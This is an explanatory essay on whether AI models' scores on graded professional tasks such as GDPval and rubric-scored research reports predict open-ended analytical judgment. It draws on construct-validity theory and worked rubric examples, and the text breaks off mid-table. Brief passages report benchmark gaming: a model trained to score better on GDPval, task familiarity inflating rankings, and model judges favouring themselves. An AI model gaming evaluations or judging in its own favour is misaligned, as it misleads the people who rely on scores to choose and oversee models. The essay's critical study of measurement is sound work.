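# Whether strength on graded professional tasks predicts open-ended analytical judgment in AI models

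## What a graded score measures and what analytical judgment is

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, calculate and operate other software. Developers and outside testers rank these models. For some rankings, each model produces a piece of professional work, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a research report, and graders score it. People who choose a model to help with research often also want sound reasoning on questions that nobody can settle by looking up the answer. Whether the rankings predict that kind of reasoning is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on what the two abilities are.

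A charity might ask a model for next year's budget as a spreadsheet and supply a brief with the expected grants, the salaries of six staff, a rent increase in April and a reserve of three months' costs. A grader with the brief can check that every item appears, that the rent rises in the right month, and that the totals add up and change correctly when someone edits a salary. Two graders who disagree can settle most of their differences by opening the file. The charity's director might then ask the same model whether immigration erodes public support for social spending. A grader can check that the studies in the answer exist, that the figures match the originals and that the prose is clear. The grader can't check the conclusion in the same way, since teams of researchers who analysed the same data on this question came to different conclusions.

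The spreadsheet is a graded deliverable, a finished piece of work that graders score against a list of criteria or against another person's version. The list of criteria is a rubric. Its items usually carry weights, and the grader marks each one as met or not met. Where graders compare versions instead, as professionals do in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, the usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer one output to the other. A win rate means little unless the reader knows whether ties count as wins, half-wins or nothing. The grader may be a person or a model judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a method for scoring them. Many benchmarks rely on reference answers, which the makers fix in advance and use to mark each response. An arithmetic problem has a reference answer. The charity's budget does not quite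 have one, because many layouts would do, but the brief specifies enough of it for graders to use a rubric.

Open-ended analytical judgment means weighing evidence and arguments to reach a defensible conclusion where no agreed answer exists. The immigration question calls for it because it is a contested empirical question, meaning a question of fact on which competent researchers with the same evidence reach different conclusions. It is possible to write a rubric for such a question, but if the criteria include the correct conclusion, they make one researcher's opinion the reference answer. If they leave the conclusion out, they tend to cover features that a weak analysis can also have, such as the number of studies and the mention of counterarguments. Criteria can instead check particular steps of reasoning, but they then catch only the mistakes that the rubric's author foresaw.

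Graded work also requires some judgment. For example, a budget brief may list a grant that the funder has yet to confirm, and a good accountant will flag it. This overlap is the main reason to expect models' ranks on graded tasks to predict their ranks on open-ended analysis at all.

### The parts of judgment

Someone answering the immigration question first has to decide exactly what to ask. "Immigration" may mean the number of foreign-born residents or the number who arrived last year, and "support" may mean survey answers or votes on a budget. They then have to weigh sources of unequal quality. A comparison of twenty countries in a single year usually deserves less weight than a study that follows the same towns before and after newcomers arrive, and a lobby group's pamphlet deserves less than either.

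Some of the arguments an analyst considers will be flawed. Suppose an author argues that immigration doesn't erode support for welfare because countries with many immigrants also have generous welfare states. A careful reader notices that rich countries can afford generous welfare and also attract migrants, so the pattern could appear even if immigration did erode support. A good analyst also states how uncertain the conclusion is and why. The conclusion should change when the evidence changes, for example when the main study is retracted, but not when the user merely repeats an objection more firmly.

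A model that reliably spots bad arguments may still be overconfident, or may choose a poor question and answer it well. There is no reason to assume in advance that a single score measures how well a model judges arguments, calibrates its confidence and chooses questions.

### Construct validity and its two threats

Psychologists have long had to defend tests of abilities that they cannot observe directly. In the early 1950s, an American Psychological Association committee deciding what researchers should investigate before publishing a test distinguished four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), by two of the committee's members, explained the newest type, construct validity, which is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that its users say it measures. A construct is an attribute that a psychologist postulates in people and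 expects to show up in their test performance, such as anxiety proneness or the ability to plan experiments.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance on a different task of interest. In their example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about, and in that case the correlation is enough. Content validity is the degree to which the test items fairly sample the tasks of interest. When the test is a work sample, the behaviour in it may be an end in itself, as it is for the charity that wants budgets. Construct validity has to be considered when no available measure of the quality of interest is fully adequate, as is the case with open-ended judgment.

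Cronbach and Meehl also describe a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures anxiety proneness, rival explanations matter, such as that it measures academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aim. Both sets of correlations support the anxiety interpretation, because measures of the same thing should agree (convergent evidence) and measures of different things should not (discriminant evidence).

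Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of what people take a score to mean, not of the test itself. He described two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability, and construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability.

As a test of judgment, the budget task badly underrepresents the skill. The brief has already settled the question, the figures come from one trusted source, and no new evidence arrives halfway through. A rubric for the immigration answer can also be too narrow if it gives a point for each relevant study but has no criterion for how much weight each study receives. Graders may add irrelevant variance by favouring a budget with tidy colours and a summary tab, or an immigration answer that is longer and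 sounds more confident. Messick also includes irrelevant easiness, as when a musician in a sight-reading exercise happens to know the piece already. A model would have the same advantage if it had trained on hundreds of similar budgets, or on a published review of the immigration literature that it could paraphrase. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a sound analysis fails because of a fussy file format.

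What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim, and Messick concedes that the matter is contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" described in American teaching standards. Similarly, the charity wanted a readable budget, so a grader who rewards spreadsheet layout measures budgeting correctly. Points for layout contaminate the score only when someone reads it as evidence of judgment.

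Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the grading or draws a new sample of questions. It includes inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent graders agree on the same outputs. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since graders who only counted words would agree perfectly without measuring anything of interest. But low reliability limits validity, because a ranking that changes with every regrading cannot predict much. A score can also have construct validity without predictive validity, or the reverse. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that two tests of economic benchmarks for the leading models gave conflicting results. One was a structural test of whether these benchmarks stand apart from other benchmarks as a group, and the other was a predictive test that leaves out one benchmark at a time.

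### From first place to the best reasoning

With these terms the inference from a leaderboard to a research assistant can be set out in steps.

1. The model's first place is real. This needs evidence of reliability: margins of error, repeated grading, agreement among graders, and a lead larger than the noise.
2. The model came first because its work was better. This needs checks that length, formatting or prior familiarity with the tasks did not produce the lead.
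3. The model would also come first on professional tasks outside the benchmark. This needs fresh tasks, preferably from other occupations and with other graders.
4. Across models, skill at professional tasks goes together with open-ended judgment. This needs a separate measure of judgment that covers its several parts, and scores for the same models on both measures.
5. The connection is close enough to pick out the best reasoner among the few leading models, on the question at hand. This needs a correlation within that leading group, and some idea of how much each model's quality varies from one question to the next.

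One shortcut, modelled on the block test, would be to record models' ranks on graded tasks, later collect expert ratings of the same models' answers to open questions, and calculate how closely the two orders agree, without explaining why they do. But the expert ratings are themselves a doubtful measure of judgment. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity", which might be no better a sample of the trait than the test being examined. They thought this difficulty could be overcome. People once had only touch to judge temperature by, and it was a poor criterion. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch, then proved more consistent and fitted into a theory of heat, and eventually replaced it. A test of judgment could likewise begin from imperfect expert ratings, provided that other evidence accumulates to support it.

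Even a first-place ranking may not reflect a real difference between models. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software repairs, uses automated tests to mark each repair as passed or failed. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs and found that adjacent entries in its top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests. On another benchmark, ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten, but all ten tie when the only criterion is whether they match the median human. A rubric that marks each item only as met or not met can also hide differences among the top models, which are usually the ones people are choosing between.

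### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the most direct check on current practice in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded these articles. They found that 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly light evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

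The review provides limited evidence about professional deliverables because fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer, while 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. On 46 articles that two reviewers coded, their agreement was a middling 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This is a considerable gap because, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the comparison of models has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs.

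Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to test precisely, measure only that ability, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test items leaking into training data), compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim to validity. In their worked example, they judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people interpret its scores as measuring "logical reasoning". Inferring from a model's work on budgets that it can judge disputed evidence extends the interpretation even further.

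*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further, concluding from these findings that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack validity evidence. This seems too strong. A test may still measure what its makers intended even if they never defended its validity, and the verdict on GSM8K is favourable even though its makers published no error analysis.

### Benchmarks as rankings

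*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026) defends benchmarks for their rankings, finding that their main scientific product is the ranking of models rather than the measurement of how good each one is. Moritz Hardt still thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

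The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. In an earlier essay of the same title, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, trained the main models on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2019 test in which models' accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points on a new set of ImageNet pictures, but their order barely changed. Koyejo compares such rankings to a compass, which can guide a search but cannot certify that anything is fit for use.

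Someone choosing between research assistants mostly needs to know how they rank, so this defence is relevant. It supports expecting a similar ranking on new tasks of the same kind. But the image tests all had reference answers and called for the same basic skill, so they provide no evidence about whether rankings on professional deliverables carry over to contested questions. Hardt's essay also gives reasons why rankings may not stay stable for language models. Testers cannot control what a model saw in training, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding a weak model can change which models come out on top. Models used as judges are also biased in their own favour.

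Some direct evidence supports the worry about cramming. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, and found that the rankings agreed much better after every model received the same kind of preparation by reinforcement learning (training through rewards). The result also partly supports Hardt, since the shared preparation made the order more stable. However, published leaderboards generally rank models as released, with whatever preparation each developer gave them.

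## Professional deliverables compared by experts in GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do work that employers pay for. Professional graders compare a model's document with one made by another professional and write down why they prefer one. If the ranking reflects analytical judgment, those reasons should show some sign of it.

### How OpenAI built and graded the tasks

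For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out those done mostly away from a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges.

Professionals then wrote the tasks. They had at least four years of experience in their occupations, and fourteen on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced in response. Reviewers checked every task at least three times, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, thirty per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation,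 and all the results below come from these. These tasks take an expert nearly seven hours on average.

To grade a task, a professional from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human version, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

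Graders rated each model deliverable as better than, as good as, or worse than the human one. OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. If a model wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50, it scores 50% on this measure, even though the professionals won more often than it did. Counting each tie as half a win would give 40%, and counting only wins would give 30%.

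Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models in the original test, where graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper also states that models matched or beat the experts in just over half the tasks, which does not fit this figure. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), puts Claude at just under half. The win rates listed in the paper rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, from spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, from summer 2025.

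### The leading models in autumn 2026

Those results are now out of date, and the best guide to current models is *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers. It uses the same 220 published tasks but changes both the grader and the scale. Artificial Analysis lets each model search the web and run code for up to 250 turns, then has a language model, drawn from a panel of three, compare anonymized submissions from two models. Professionals do no grading, and the comparisons include no human deliverables. The result is an Elo rating, a scale from chess in which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it. A high rating therefore shows that a model beats other models, but not how it compares with a professional.

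In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about ±26 points, so the differences among these three are too small to rank them reliably. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons. The amount of computation matters more than the choice among the top few models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at its highest effort setting and 1753 at the next one down. That 77-point gap is more than twice the 36 points between its higher score and first place.

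The GDPval-AA order also differs from Artificial Analysis' ranking of general ability, which covers coding, science and factual knowledge as well as office work. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Gemini 4 Carbon slightly ahead of Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5.5 is first, Fable 5.2 sixth and Gemini 4 Carbon fourteenth. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen, perhaps only because Artificial Analysis had not run the newest ones. So a model's rank on deliverables does not closely match even its rank on a broad average of other tests, most of which have reference answers or automated checks.

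Models' familiarity with the tasks could also affect the ranking. Anyone has been able to download the tasks since September 2025, and OpenAI reported that it had successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its general index to prevent gaming, and it later dropped GDPval-AA from that index.

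Comparisons with people have to come from other sources, and recent results are mixed. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave twelve junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from a benchmark run by Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data. The tasks were well defined and of medium length. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all twenty attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to open-endedness, but they give reason not to treat a perfect score on accounting tasks as a sign of general professional competence.

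### What the graders rewarded

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025, but its particular strengths matter more here than its rank. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it excelled on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled on accuracy, meaning following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. Claude led for every type of output file except plain text, where GPT-5 led, although all models had low win rates there.

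Plain text has little layout to judge, so this pattern suggests that appearance contributed to Claude's wins on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appearance. As the paper notes, plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and to be of a different kind, so they may be harder for models.

The graders' written reasons partly support the same reading. OpenAI sorted these reasons into categories, assigning one to each deliverable. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Gemini and Grok often promised files but did not provide them, or ignored the reference data. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. The paper does not single out weak reasoning as a cause of defeat. A grader who thought a memo drew the wrong conclusion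 from its figures may have recorded this as inaccuracy, but it is unclear how often this happened.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 with a long set of instructions, mostly about appearance, including fonts, legible charts and text running off the page. It told the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it before submitting. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. OpenAI also told the model to check its work against the request, so layout may not account for the whole gain. But the instructions could not have improved the model's ability to weigh evidence, and a gain of that size could easily reorder a close ranking.

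OpenAI also measured how closely graders agree, which indicates how far a single verdict can be trusted. It scores a verdict 1 if the grader prefers the model's version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and defines the agreement of two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and OpenAI's automated grader. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would average 56%. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and lower for the strong models that people most want to rank.

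In a follow-up, other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of these ratings they preferred the model's version. The most common rating was that the model's work was acceptable but not as good as the human's, and about 3% of the failures would have been catastrophic in real use. With nearly two thousand comparisons per model, much of the disagreement between individual graders averages out, but a preference that most graders share, such as one for tidy slides, does not.

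### Which parts of judgment the tasks require

An analyst of the immigration question first has to decide exactly what to ask, but in GDPval the request mostly specifies this. Professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the paper acknowledges that in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is.

In one experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. This is some evidence that doing a specified task and working out what the task is are partly separate skills. But OpenAI tested only GPT-5, so the experiment can't show whether shorter requests would change how models rank.

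GDPval tasks also come with most of the evidence already chosen. They include between zero and 38 reference files. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that when a benchmark's makers supply a curated set of sources, they have already selected the evidence. Assessing a grant application from a prepared dossier is a different job from finding the relevant papers in a whole archive. A model may still need to notice that one supplied file contradicts another, but it seldom has to decide whether a source belongs in the argument.

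GDPval also doesn't test whether models change their minds. Each model gets one attempt, with no dialogue or second draft. The test therefore can't include OpenAI's examples of a lawyer who revises a brief after hearing from the client, or one who has to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right response. Graders also can't see how a model responds to new data or to a user who merely objects. The paper's other exclusions, such as tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or on conversation with colleagues, remove more occasions for judgment. A good deliverable may still express uncertainty well, and a grader can reward this, but the published results don't include a separate score for it.

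Hua and colleagues reasonably judge such omissions by what a benchmark's makers claim to measure. A benchmark has a gap if its score leaves out something covered by that claim. If the missing part belongs only to the wider job, the score is still valid for its own claim, and the makers should state the claim's limits. OpenAI claims to measure the quality of self-contained digital work, and it expects models to take over routine tasks and leave people more time for the "creative, judgment-heavy parts of work". Taking a high win rate as evidence about those parts would be the reader's mistake.

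### One task in detail

Artificial Analysis displays the full request for one of the published tasks. The sound technician of a touring band must draw a stage plot, a plan that shows each venue where the musicians and their equipment go. The band has two singers (Vox1 and Vox2), a drummer, a guitarist and a bassist. Everyone needs a wedge, a floor speaker that lets musicians hear themselves. The singers also use earpieces, and the bassist's accordion and acoustic guitar each need a small box that connects them to the sound desk.

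Much of the difficulty is in reading carefully. Stage right means the performers' right, so it is on the left of a plan drawn with the front of the stage at the bottom. The drummer wants a wedge diagonally in front, at about ten o'clock. Since the drummer faces the bottom of the page, the wedge belongs below the kit and to the right. A hasty reader might take ten o'clock from the page instead and put the wedge above the kit and to the left.

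The request is also unclear in two places. It places the drum kit "center down stage", which strictly means near the audience, where drummers rarely sit. It also routes the guitar through the guitarist's wedge but excludes instrument microphones, so it is unclear whether the guitar belongs on the list of inputs. A working technician would probably call the band to check, but a model has to make an assumption and can at best state it.

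| Feature that a grader could compare | What settles it | Does it need a contested judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| One landscape page, saved as a PDF | Opening the file | No |
| Five wedges, four voice microphones, two connection boxes and two earpiece feeds | Counting them against the request | No |
| Position of the drummer's wedge | Working out which way the drummer faces | No |
| Wedge numbers, counterclockwise from stage right | Counting, once the drum kit has a place | No |
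| Position of the drum kit | Asking the band | No, though a model must use some judgment |
| Whether the guitar appears as an input | Asking the band or the venue | No, though a model must use some judgment |
| Clear icons and an uncluttered page | The grader's eye | No, it is partly a matter of taste |

The band's members know the answer to every open point except the last. The technician never has to weigh conflicting studies, as they might if the singers asked whether earpieces protect hearing better than wedges. The example shows that a task can be realistic, laborious and easy to get wrong without involving a contested question. It is only one task from a visual trade, however, and a request to a lawyer or a financial analyst can leave much more open.

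### Presentation as part of the work

Defenders of GDPval can reply that presentation is part of professional quality, as it was for the charity's budget. A stage plot, for example, fails at its only purpose if the venue misreads it. Patwardhan and colleagues count the graders' attention to structure, style and format as an advantage of the benchmark, though their stated reason is that it makes the dataset useful for testing automated graders.

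Many of the tasks also call for judgment. A technology lawyer quoted in the paper found that the legal tasks involved ambiguous facts and business aims that had to be reconciled with the law. A government professional thought that many tasks required nuanced decisions and combining several sources. OpenAI picked these quotations, so they are weak evidence of how common such tasks are, but there is no reason to doubt that such tasks exist. Experts who compare whole documents can also reward insights that the author of a rubric would not have foreseen.

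This reply successfully defends GDPval as a measure of professional work, but it is much less useful for finding out which model reasons best about disputed evidence. The grader gives one verdict on the whole document, so a memo with a better argument can lose to one with better charts, and the win rate doesn't show when this has happened. GPT-5 did well on accuracy, but this kind of accuracy is different from judgment, because an analyst can follow every instruction, add up every column correctly and still trust the wrong study.

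AA-Briefcase, a newer test by Artificial Analysis, tries to score analysis, presentation and correctness separately. Models work on business projects that span several weeks and come with thousands of files. Judges decide which of two submissions has the deeper and better-structured analysis, and separately which one looks more professional, while a rubric covers the points that have definite answers. If models ranked differently on analysis than on presentation, the separate rankings would be better evidence about judgment than any overall win rate. The test is still a limited measure of judgment because its judges are language models, its headline rating combines the three scores, and models have no internet access, so the files are their only evidence.

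Existing benchmarks cover only a small part of the work people do, even for ordinary deliverables. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a language model to match the tasks in 29 benchmarks to an official American list of occupations. It found at least five matching test items for only 924 of 18,797 work tasks, in 208 of 923 occupations, and estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls these figures provisional because leaving out other benchmarks biases the coverage estimates downwards. Mercor also gains if customers believe that more tests are needed, since it supplies AI developers and other businesses with evaluations and training data (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). *AI Agents for Human Work*, a separate project that maps benchmarks to occupations, also found that coverage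 is narrow, with tests of AI agents concentrated on programming while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

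## Research reports scored against rubrics

Unlike GDPval's single verdict on a whole document, a rubric can score separately how well the document weighs its evidence. Benchmark makers often use rubrics to score deep research agents, language models that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. These reports are closer to open-ended analysis than a budget is. Whether their scores reflect judgment depends on the rubric's criteria and how the points are combined.

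### How ResearchRubrics scores a report

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the data company Scale AI, built *ResearchRubrics* from 101 requests in areas such as business planning, consumer research and history. Each request has its own rubric of 20 to 43 criteria, with 2,593 in all. One expert drafted the request and its criteria, a second criticised them until both were satisfied, and a third did a final review. No model wrote any of the criteria. However, "expert" here means someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. These experts worked only in areas they knew, but someone who wrote a rubric on a historical dispute need not have been a historian.

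The criteria fall under six axes. Explicit requirements are what the user asks for, and implicit requirements are what a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Synthesis means connecting several sources instead of listing what each one found. The other three axes are the use of references, the quality of communication, and following instructions about format or tone.

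Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Negative weights are for faults, such as factual errors or padding. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark a criterion as mandatory, and smaller ones mark it as optional. A model judge gives each criterion a mark of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if the report partly satisfies it and 0 if not. The score is then:

score = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

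The formula adds up the points from all the criteria, so a mandatory criterion is just a heavily weighted one. A report that misses one loses four or five points but can make them up on other criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% can therefore mean either that a report has dangerous gaps in the essentials or that it is sound but lacks polish.

### Which criteria models missed

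In the original test of three commercial systems from 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's system 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Missed implicit requirements and failures of synthesis together made up 45–50% of all failures. This is a share of failures, not a failure rate, so it is high partly because the rubrics contain so many implicit criteria. Missing an implicit requirement is usually a gap in coverage, like the forgotten side effects, and need not involve a mistake in weighing evidence. Synthesis is closer to judgment, but a report can identify a trend across ten studies without noticing that eight of them are poor.

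More recent systems still miss many criteria on tests of this kind. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve agents on 203 Chinese and English requests with 4,014 criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 56.1%, and the other ten scored below 50%. The requests differ from those in ResearchRubrics, so the similar top scores don't mean that progress has stopped. About 40% of the criteria name a particular number, event or document, and a common failure was a fluent report that left out such details. Some agents also used data from after the date the user specified. Two sometimes asked the user a question instead of writing a report. Finding out what the user means can be good judgment in ordinary use, but nobody was there to reply in this test, so these agents could end up with nothing to score.

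A stricter test of synthesis compares models' conclusions about health with those of published systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that the best of seven recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored only 0.411 in September 2026, where 1 is full agreement on the facts. The best score when the benchmark came out was 0.337.

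### A worked example

Suppose a rubric for the immigration question has the criteria below, weighted on the ResearchRubrics scale. Report A covers every topic on the list but treats the twenty-country comparison and the town study as equally good evidence. Report B explains why the town study deserves more weight but leaves out two topics.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
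| Reaches a conclusion and ties it to the evidence | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the comparison of twenty countries | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the study of towns before and after newcomers arrive | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Defines "support" for social spending | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a source for each factual claim | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Distinguishes pensions from unemployment benefits | +2 | Yes | No |
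| Covers the history of American welfare policy | +2 | Yes | No |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −5 | No | No |

The positive weights add up to 20. Report A scores 20/20, or 100%, and Report B scores 16/20, or 80%. Report A scores higher despite its worse reasoning because no criterion covers the weighing of the two studies.

If the rubric gains a criterion worth 5 points for giving the town study more weight and explaining why, the maximum rises to 25. Report A keeps its 20 points and scores 80%, while Report B has 21 and now leads with 84%. This reversal depends on the new criterion's weight, because the two topics that Report B omits are worth 4 points together. If the criterion is also worth 4 points, the reports tie at 83%, and if it is worth 3, Report A leads by 87% to 83%. Report A would also lead if the judge gave it half marks on the 5-point criterion for at least describing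 how both studies worked, since it would then score 22.5 out of 25, or 90%.

The rubric could also include a 4-point penalty for treating the two studies as equally strong. Without partial credit, Report A would then fall to 16/25, or 64%.

### Conclusions the author did not foresee

Suppose Report C covers every topic on the list and also points out that many long-standing residents moved away as the newcomers arrived. The surveys before and after therefore questioned different people, and support for welfare might have held up only because its opponents had left. Report C rates the town study no better than the comparison of countries and concludes that the evidence doesn't settle the question. It misses the 5 points for favouring the town study and incurs the 4-point penalty. It scores 64%, the same as Report A, which didn't assess the quality of the studies at all.

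A rubric written before the reports are seen reflects its author's view of which studies matter and which are strong. On a contested question, another expert might write a rubric that ranks the same reports differently. More consistent grading does not remove this dependence on the author, because a judge who applies the rubric perfectly still applies the author's view.

LifeSearch is designed to leave room for other answers. When a user asks for recommendations, its criteria assess how thoroughly the report compares the options and whether the recommended option meets the user's constraints. Criteria that mention particular examples are optional unless the user asked for them. This works well when the person writing the criteria knows that several answers are acceptable, but a report can't get credit for raising an objection that person didn't think of.

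### Criteria from survey articles and from models

Sharma and colleagues needed more than 2,800 hours of work to write rubrics by hand for 101 requests, so other researchers have looked for faster ways to produce criteria.

Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) built *ResearchQA* from survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic. A small OpenAI model drew 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria from surveys in 75 fields. The surveys supply specialist knowledge that may be missing from ResearchRubrics. When 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise checked a sample, they thought 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer.

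But the model also rated each question from 1 to 10 for how much experts' answers would vary, and the researchers dropped every question that scored above 4. This makes grading easier and removes most of the questions that call for open-ended judgment. They would probably have dropped the immigration question. Many of the criteria for the remaining questions require an answer to mention a particular fact, such as that a certain knee operation preserves a ligament.

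The best system, from Perplexity, achieved 75% coverage. It fully met about half of the criteria on the limitations of a method or on comparisons, which come closest to weighing evidence. Limitations account for only 2.7% of the criteria and comparisons for 14.2%, so a system could improve a good deal at both without raising its overall coverage much. When the researchers removed a 250-word limit, the same system's answers grew from an average of 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage rose from 76% to 85% on a smaller set of questions.

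Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) relied on models for almost every part of training *QUEST*, a family of research agents that anyone can download. For each open-ended task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the request, the detailed criteria, their weights and a reference report. The criteria cover instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. A judge scores the agent's report and the reference report on every criterion. The final score is the agent's total divided by the sum of the two totals, so a score above 0.5 means the agent beat the reference. The researchers chose this method after finding that grading reports without a reference gave nearly full marks about half the time.

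"Insight" could include good judgment, but in QUEST a single model, Claude, decides what counts as insight, how much it matters and what a good example looks like. An agent that reasons better than Claude, but in an unfamiliar way, may get no credit. Sharma and colleagues also found that when a model expanded their human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between model judges and people fell by 15 to 20 points.

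### Short answers and research problems in FrontierScience

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI scored the same models on two sets of problems. The Olympiad set has 100 published problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each with a short reference answer. The Research set has 60 published problems that a scientist might meet during a project, each taking at least three to five hours. These are graded on 10-point rubrics, and a model passes a problem if it earns at least seven points.

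OpenAI's paper gives GPT-5.2's Olympiad and Research scores and Gemini 3 Pro's Olympiad score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives the scores of the other three models. Gemini's Research score comes from AI CERTs, a weaker secondary source.

| Model | Olympiad (short answers) | Research (rubrics) |
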